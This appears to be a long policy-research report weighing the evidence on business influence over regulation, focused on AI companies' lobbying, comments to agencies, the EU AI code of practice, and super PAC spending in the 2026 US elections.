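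Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) describes a count of the groups that policy historians credited with significant changes in American policy. These were often advocacy groups that claimed to speak for the public, although businesses and trade associations were far more numerous. The count is useful because it does not depend on polls or lobbying records. But it covers only changes that happened, and much business lobbying aims to prevent change.

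### Comments on draft rules

Most binding federal policy comes from agencies rather than Congress. In 2015 agencies issued 3,410 rules, about 30 for every law Congress passed that year, according to figures in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019). An agency normally publishes a draft, invites written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule. It must consider the comments but does not have to follow them. Researchers therefore have a dated record of what each group asked for and what the agency changed afterwards.

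*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on about 30 rules, from 1994 to 2001, with the changes between the rules' draft and final versions. It found that only business comments had an important influence on the final rules, and that this influence grew with business's share of the comments. The Center for American Progress notes that business sent more than 57% of the comments in this study and public interest groups sent 6%. For a set of air pollution rules covering more than 100 industries, business sent 81% and public interest groups sent 4%.

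These were mostly routine rules that few outsiders follow. The method also relies on what people wrote down, so it could miss the influence of a company that had already persuaded the agency in private and sent only a short letter of support. And an agency may follow a business comment because the comment is right. Companies know their own machinery and costs, and Yackee cites evidence that officials pay more attention to technical arguments than to the moral and personal ones citizens tend to make.

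Later research has found business influence at other stages. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed before agencies could issue them. This review comes at the end of the process, after the public has commented. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the reviewers, but not when only public interest groups did. Yackee reports that the text of lobbied rules changed by 18% on average.

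It is unclear how large this influence is. In *Failure to Capture*, Scheffler (2020) says the academic literature gives little guidance on how far businesses get the results they want. He examined one major rule in detail, the Department of Transportation's 2015 standard for railway tank cars, and found several limits on what business could achieve. A single rule cannot settle the general question, but it shows that statistical studies can miss cases where an industry wins many small amendments and still loses on the main point. Yackee's study of 36 transport rules also found that business influenced some of them but did not dominate. She thought comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent this by giving the department another source of information.

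None of this amounts to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires harm to the public. *Comments that Count*, a study of corporate governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), comes closer because it finds that companies' influence on the rules harmed shareholders. Public companies mostly wrote letters that favoured their managers, and the SEC was more likely to cite these letters in its final rules, and to make material changes because of them, than other letters.

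### Companies that support stricter rules

All these researchers had to decide what business wanted. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) tested the assumption that it wants less regulation, using the reports that American lobbyists must file. They began with 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020 and kept the 127,850 that dealt with relevant kinds of regulation and came from companies with published accounts. They classified about 3,000 by hand and used these to train two statistical models, which classified the rest.

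| Reports with a clear position | For stricter rules | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified by hand | 1,434 | 387 | 79% |
| First model (logistic regression) | 33,203 | 1,086 | 97% |
| Second model (support vector machine) | 32,265 | 1,152 | 97% |

Klement's *Companies don't always oppose regulation* gives a lower figure, with companies supporting new regulation in about two thirds of the clear cases. The exact share is not very reliable. Almost three quarters of the reports took no clear position, and companies may be more willing to put support in writing than opposition. The gap between 79% and 97% also suggests that the models missed a good deal of opposition. Searching for the words "support" and "oppose" would have been no more accurate, because a company can "support" a resolution that strikes down an environmental rule.

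The comparison between companies is more informative, since many of these errors should affect large and small companies alike. Macedoni and Weinberger found that larger companies were more likely to favour stricter rules, whether they measured size by sales, employees or market share. But in the preferred estimate of the 2024 draft, a company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to favour them. There was little variation to explain, because 97% of the classified reports were in favour.

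The newer version, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), uses just over 20,000 reports and finds a much larger effect. In their summary for ProMarket, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales raises the chance of support by 12 percentage points among companies with the same amount of physical capital. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but its size evidently depends on how the authors classify reports and which companies they compare.

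The paper explains the link with size as a version of raising rivals' costs, and some of its more detailed results fit that explanation. The link is stronger in concentrated industries, where a competitor's exit is worth more, and in more heavily regulated ones. The paper also tests whether large companies back rules in order to shape them, to signal quality or to improve their reputation, and finds that none of these motives accounts for the pattern. Its main example is the American tobacco law of 2009, which Philip Morris, the market leader, supported and smaller cigarette makers fought. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

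Companies with a lot of physical capital or debt tended to oppose regulation, probably because they would find it harder to adapt. If the same pattern holds in AI, developers who rent their computing power would be more likely to support regulation than companies that have borrowed to build data centres. Nobody has tested that prediction with these data, which end in 2020.

### Whether regulation raises concentration

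A large company that supports a rule because it expects it to hurt smaller rivals may be wrong about the effect. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Websites commonly use outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, measure traffic or host videos. Many vendors collect visitors' personal data, and under the GDPR a website can be responsible for what they do with it.

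In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which technology vendors more than 27,000 websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. A week after it took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They mostly dropped small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Much of the increase came from the growing shares of Google and Facebook.

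Concentration can rise in this way even when the largest company loses business. Suppose one vendor serves 60 websites and four others serve 10 each. Their shares are 60% and 10%, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is 4,000. If every vendor then loses 3 websites, the large vendor has 57 of the remaining 85, or 67%, and the index rises 19% to about 4,770.

Christian Peukert and colleagues found something very similar in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), which followed 110,000 websites for 18 months. Vendors in general lost customers, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites not subject to the law also used fewer vendors. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues concluded that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which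 new ones appeared.

However, Johnson and his co-authors found that by the end of 2018, both the fall in the use of vendors and the rise in concentration had disappeared overall. They lasted only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. The rebound could mean that small vendors learned to comply, or that websites stopped worrying after regulators issued few fines. If the second explanation is right, better enforcement would have kept the market more concentrated for longer.

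Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. Macedoni and Weinberger report that more businesses close when regulation of an industry increases, and that small firms account for all of the additional closures, though they say this does not prove that regulation was the cause. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), argue that regulation and lobbying have made new American firms less likely to enter profitable industries than they once were. But Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), measured how much federal regulation applied to each industry and found that the more heavily regulated ones had not lost more of their start-ups.

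These results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on the rule. The GDPR applied to small vendors as well as large ones, and it made every website think about whom it could trust with data. Laws such as California's SB 53 put lighter duties on frontier developers below a revenue threshold than on those above it, so they are likely to do less harm to small competitors. Businesses that buy AI are in a position closer to that of the websites under the GDPR. If they become liable for what a model does, they may prefer a famous supplier, as the websites apparently did, and lighter duties for small suppliers would not prevent that.

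### Why influence is hard to measure

Nearly all this evidence is observational, meaning that researchers could not decide who lobbied or on what. Groups choose which issues to lobby on, and Judge-Lord suggests in *Policy Influence* that campaigners' decisions to mobilise public pressure may depend on how likely they think they are to succeed. The same problem affects studies of companies.

An industry might face 50 friendly bills, on which it would win 80% of the time without lobbying, and 50 hostile ones, on which it would win 20% of the time. If it lobbies only on the friendly bills, lobbying will appear to quadruple its chances even if it has no effect. If it lobbies only on the hostile bills and doubles its chances to 40%, it will still win less often where it lobbies than where it doesn't, and a careless researcher would conclude that lobbying backfires.

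Experiments can avoid this problem, though they are rare. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees would be donors, and told the others only that they would be local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would meet donors. This is good evidence that money buys access to politicians, but the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any policy.

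Agenda control is harder to study because it leaves no vote to count. Gilens and Page could include only policies that pollsters had asked about, and Baumgartner and his colleagues only those that someone was lobbying on. Researchers who use comments on draft rules miss the drafts that never appeared. Yackee and her colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying transport rules for which the department had invited comments before writing a draft. Early commenters strongly affected what the drafts contained, and sometimes stopped regulation they did not want. In a survey, lobbyists also told Yackee about private conversations with officials at this stage, which seemed to add some proposals to the agenda and keep others off it.

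Private contact between lobbyists and officials is hard to detect. Wiedemann notes in *Firm Lobbying in the European Union* that both sides may have reasons to hide it. He measures lobbying by companies' meetings with the European Commission, which leaves out phone calls, dinners and any other contact not recorded in an official calendar.

The structural power that Block and Lindblom describe could distort the statistics most. If a finance minister drops a tax because she expects companies to invest elsewhere, a researcher who compares lobbying spending with results will record a success for business with no spending behind it. The more often this happens, the weaker the link between lobbying and success will look. The weak effect of resources in Baumgartner's 98 issues could therefore mean that business has little power, or that it has so much that it seldom needs to lobby.

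## Interview and document studies of AI companies' influence

To study the private contacts that statistics miss, researchers have to interview people who were involved or obtain the documents that companies sent. Several have done this for AI policy. Their studies are smaller and less systematic than the statistical ones, but they examine AI companies directly.

### What policy experts told interviewers

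Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The interviewees, mostly American, included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and campaign groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

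Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Interviewees said that some companies warn policymakers against losing an arms race with China, and that some companies' own safety frameworks become the starting point for regulation. The former staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows far better than anyone else and can produce at will.

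Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. One expert said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. Another said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

Academic capture, in which companies influence research through money and access to computing power, came up in ten interviews. A company can fund academics who already agree with it, and this influence is hard to prove because they would have said the same things anyway. Information management, which usually means withholding information, came up in nine interviews. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

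Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two played it down. One said that developers were not trying to protect a market position because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a good argument. The third, the former staffer, described something close to raising rivals' costs, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does so that competitors have to pay for it too.

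Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. There was little to capture, since Congress had passed no general law on these models. The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation should achieve, naming 14 goals, of which only preventing harm had wide support. Capture would therefore be hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

The counts reflect what informed outsiders noticed after being given a list, not how often companies use each channel. With only 17 interviews, the difference between 15 and 13 is meaningless. Nobody from a developer took part, so the evidence about motives is second-hand. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Donations came up as an important channel in only four interviews, but the interviews took place before AI investors and executives pledged tens of millions of dollars to political funds.

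### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss articles on AI regulation. They used these discussions and earlier research to develop a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
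| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move between government and industry, or own shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through a consortium, enlisting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, misinterpreting them, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks, officials who repeat industry's arguments |

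They then applied the list to 100 articles and found 249 instances of the mechanisms on it. They drew 25 of the articles at random from the experts' collection of articles on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025.

The results depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The Reuters sample is fairer, but reporters can cover public lawsuits more easily than private meetings, so its low figure for lobbying is weak evidence of how much lobbying took place.

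Two people coded each article independently. At first they chose identical labels for 21 articles, shared some but not all labels on 44 and had none in common on 35. Perfect agreement would be unusual with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but no overlap on a third of the articles suggests the definitions left a lot to judgement. The coders then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. One coder had counted a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of a government, and the team later limited that label to explicit threats. Such discussions remove mistakes, but a team with different political views might have reached different conclusions.

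In 49 articles, the coders also found arguments that, in their view, served to justify capture. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12%).

Apart from efforts to influence public debate, the most common mechanisms were "disregard existing laws" (17%) and "misinterpret laws" (14%), mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Neither is direct evidence of capture. A company that trains a model on books without permission may break copyright law, but it has not changed that law. If a court makes it pay, the law has worked. Lawbreaking becomes evidence of capture if a regulator tolerates it because of the company's influence. To show that, the coders would have had to record how the authorities responded and why. One of Wei's interviewees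 said officials had let technology companies break some rules for as long as ten years because they lacked the knowledge and staff to stop them, which is a lack of capacity rather than capture.

"Government adopting industry framing" comes closer to capture, and it appeared most often alongside the competitiveness argument. But a government may want a strong AI industry for its own reasons, as theorists of state autonomy would expect. A news report that quotes a minister on competitiveness rarely shows whether a company persuaded her or she already agreed.

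Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", but they also write that their findings show its breadth and depth, and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their list is a useful guide to what investigators should look for, but calling capture an emergency requires evidence about what governments decided and why.

### Evidence in comments to American agencies

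Some fear that AI companies will overwhelm agencies with technical material and so gain control over their decisions, which legal scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happens in public comments.

Tran and colleagues found 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI, from 10 federal agencies, that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), duplicates from mass campaigns, and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

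| Citations relative to businesses (businesses = 1) | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

*Chance could explain the difference from businesses.

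Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and most of those sources were websites. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They add that businesses' citation pattern conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy, and they suspect those calls may be a way to delay regulation.

Trade associations, however, cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did, and more than twice as many government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources while their associations make the legal case. If so, the low figures for individual companies understate the evidence the industry as a whole supplies.

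Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies have done in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The risk of information capture may therefore come from a few organisations that keep submitting their own evidence, whatever their sector.

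About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the comment was sent. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% when universities cited theirs. Tran and colleagues present this difference only as a lead for further study.

Citations measure how well a comment is documented, not how much the regulator learns from it. A developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an agency may have no other way to get that information. The "website" category also mixes technical reports with company blog posts.

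Tran and colleagues also could not measure influence, because many of the consultations have not produced a rule. They cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

### Safety work as an argument against rules

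In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) study how companies use protective technology, and the way they describe it, to limit regulation. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks. A company can design its technology to fall outside existing law, which Wu called avoidance, or try to influence future law.

Their examples of avoidance include a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard combined encrypted data to find out whether online advertisements led to purchases in shops. Google said the encryption prevented either company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Many privacy laws apply only to such information, so a company can argue that those laws do not cover the exchange, even though it learns what it wanted to know.

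The main example of change concerns safety evaluations, the tests that developers use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. In a 2024 letter to California about SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law, Anthropic argued that the newness of the science behind these tests was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the science "nascent" in 2023. Yet both companies rely on evaluations in their voluntary frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies present the tests as rigorous enough for self-regulation but too immature for binding law, and then fund more research to improve them.

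The two positions can be consistent, because a test may be good enough for a careful company to delay a release but too unreliable to justify a fine. A better check on the argument is whether a company drops it as the science matures. Anthropic has moved in that direction. In June 2026, Amodei asked for government power to block models that fail safety tests. Anthropic's commercial position had also changed by then, so this does not prove that the earlier argument was sincere, but it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic would always call the science too young.

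Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people or that the companies' stated reasons are false. They rely largely on public letters and announcements, which are reliable evidence of what companies asked for. In 2021, for example, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. The exemption may reflect Google's influence, but it also helps universities and volunteer programmers, who had their own reasons to want it.

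### Lobby papers and the European code of practice

For *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents that companies had not published and interviewed about a dozen insiders and experts. It found that technology companies, particularly American ones, had tried to reduce the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and to keep general-purpose AI out of the law. Negotiators included general-purpose models but weakened the duties on them and left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The code sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the Act, as Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain in *The European Union's AI code of practice*.

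Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl then investigated how the code was written. The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes unequal access to these experts. The Commission held special workshops for companies that develop models. Other participants attended crowded online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers, which was true by headcount.

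The investigators also compared lobby papers with successive drafts. In confidential papers to EU governments, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one, and the third draft made that change. The drafting process also replaced a copyright duty to check other companies' datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the identical wording as a sign that the two companies coordinated. They may instead have copied a trade association's text, which would still be a joint position.

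Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing influence on a text, because the investigators had the request, the drafts before and after it, and evidence of special access. But they also describe other reasons the drafters had to give way. The Commission had promised to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, and the US government was pressing it to weaken the code. The companies could also refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and one civil society participant said the code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures. The threat of not signing resembles the investment veto that Lindblom described.

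The investigation also found that the three organisations the Commission had hired to support the drafting had ties to AI developers. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, thought the ties might be politically problematic but did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. This gave them some control over what the drafters read, but they had no say in the final decision.

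Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has a reason to select the most damaging documents. Apple, TikTok and several trade groups have rejected its claims about lobbying in Brussels, while Google and Meta did not respond, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Anyone who doubts its account of the code can at least compare the published drafts. Future investigators may have fewer documents to work with, as Privacy International warns in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* that EU institutions can now withhold whole classes of them without justifying each refusal.

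### From influence to outcomes

Interviews and lobbying documents can establish which channels companies use and what they want from policymakers. To measure the effect on policy, researchers would also need to count the requests that failed. Suppose a company asks for 50 changes to a draft and gets 15. An article about those 15 would make the company look dominant. But the company had no advantage if civil society groups also got 15 of their 50 requests, and a large one if they got only two. Even this comparison would not distinguish officials the company persuaded from those who already agreed with it.

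Someone could attempt such a count for the code of practice if the Commission released all the submissions. American AI rules often have no final text to compare. Wei and colleagues also warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate continues.

Researchers mostly propose remedies for particular channels of influence. Wei and colleagues want more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for universities and auditors, and stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government. They also want outside groups to be consulted before policies are drafted, which fits Yackee's findings on early commenters. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would do much, and many thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture. Yew and Judge propose that experts check whether protective technologies do what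 companies promise, and that regulators pay more attention to companies' business reasons for adopting them.

Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. They favour binding rules for contacts between government and industry, declarations of conflicts of interest, and independent audits. Because officials may resist such rules, they also call for protests, lawsuits and coalitions to pressure politicians. Expertise and audits would help a government that wants to restrain AI companies but doesn't know enough to do it. They would help much less where officials already share the companies' aims. Public pressure is more promising there because it can make those aims politically risky to hold.

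## Lobbying and election spending against legislative results

American companies must report every quarter what they spend on federal lobbying, and political funds must report most of their election spending. Legislatures publish their votes and the text of their laws. Anyone can therefore compare AI companies' political spending with the legislative results, although the records omit the private conversations that interviewers have tried to reconstruct.

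### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic spent $360,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, and OpenAI spent $560,000. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The older technology companies still spend more. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives first-half totals for four companies, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) adds Meta's spending and many of the subjects of the lobbying.

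| Company | First half of 2026 | Subjects in its filings include |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $13.1 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Google | about $6.5 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, software patents, copyright |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
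| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, privacy |

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, both records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their totals for the first nine months of the year were about $5.6 million and $3.8 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), bringing its nine-month total to about $19 million.

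*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million. The companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million, but both totals show a steep rise. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute.

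The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but seldom its position. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic listed a bill that would make data centres pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI listed oversight of frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that exchange information with competitors. Such protection bears directly on concentration because competitors that exchange information might collude.

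Higher spending can also be a sign of trouble. Anthropic's lobbying grew while it was fighting the Pentagon, and grew again after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it in June. Some companies also lobby for government help. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the campaign was as much about winning a supportive industrial policy as about deterring regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A company that loses a vote in Congress may therefore still gain enough from a government department to justify its spending.

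The sums are tiny for the companies involved. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $8.4 million a year on lobbying, or about 0.013% of the $65 billion annual revenue rate that Kahn reported. A company that can easily afford to spend more is probably limited by how many useful meetings it can get, so its lobbying spending is a poor measure of its influence.

### Two rival funds

Much larger amounts went into elections. A super PAC is an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, the main pro-industry super PAC, started in August 2025. Its largest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz. Its affiliates include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. HR NEWS reports in *AI Money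 Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that a nonprofit arm can also run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

The super PAC Leading the Future wants national AI rules instead of state ones, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025, CNN). Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic evidently gave more later, since Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the company supplied half of the $80 million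 Public First Action had raised.

The totals that funds announce can be much higher than the totals in their election filings. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that the fund had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million, based on a tally of federal filings by the research group OpenSecrets. Pledges and money held by affiliates may explain much of the gap, but a fund that hopes to frighten candidates also has a reason to announce the largest number it can defend.

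### The New York primary

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so safely Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who represents it. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, lost the Democratic primary there in June 2026. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York law on frontier AI, and also wanted mandatory independent safety testing. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, he was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed.

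Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and super PACs that favour AI safety spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* attributes $15 million of the support to Public First. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, led Bores 39% to 35%.

The side with more AI money lost, so the industry can hardly be said to have bought the seat. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. But the margin was small enough that the advertisements decided the race if they moved just over 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher.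 Nobody can tell from the result whether they did.

In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about warning other politicians. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. A law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, followed, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's official website. After Leading the Future took a similar approach in the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

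### The November midterms

Both funds could point to successes in November. NDTV Profit gives these figures, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

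The success rates mean little, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had been almost certain to win and 39 of them did, while only two of the other eight won. The fund would still have an 85% success rate, despite winning only a quarter of the races in which its money could have mattered.

Some evidence suggests that the true pattern was similar. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures combine the two industries, but crypto supplied much of the money, and the AI funds had mostly stopped spending by then. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how the AI funds changed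 tactics after a public backlash. HR NEWS reports his count that they had put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

The most expensive exception was the South Carolina Senate race. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

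Some of the winners may not act as their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that the fund's donors opposed. Public First's winners have clearer records on AI. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

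The election fits Peltzman's prediction that an industry gets less of what it wants as voters become more attentive. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money. But HR NEWS notes that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes, and Democrats were winning nationally for other reasons too. Data centres and cyberattacks had helped to change public opinion, so Public First cannot take much credit for the shift.

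### State laws and the attempt to override them

California came close to passing a strict law before any of this money arrived. In August 2024, the legislature approved SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first objected to the bill's prescriptive rules, but after obtaining amendments it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

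Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. Most of the industry wanted the veto, but prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. The industry may have influenced Newsom's decision, but the veto doesn't prove that it did.

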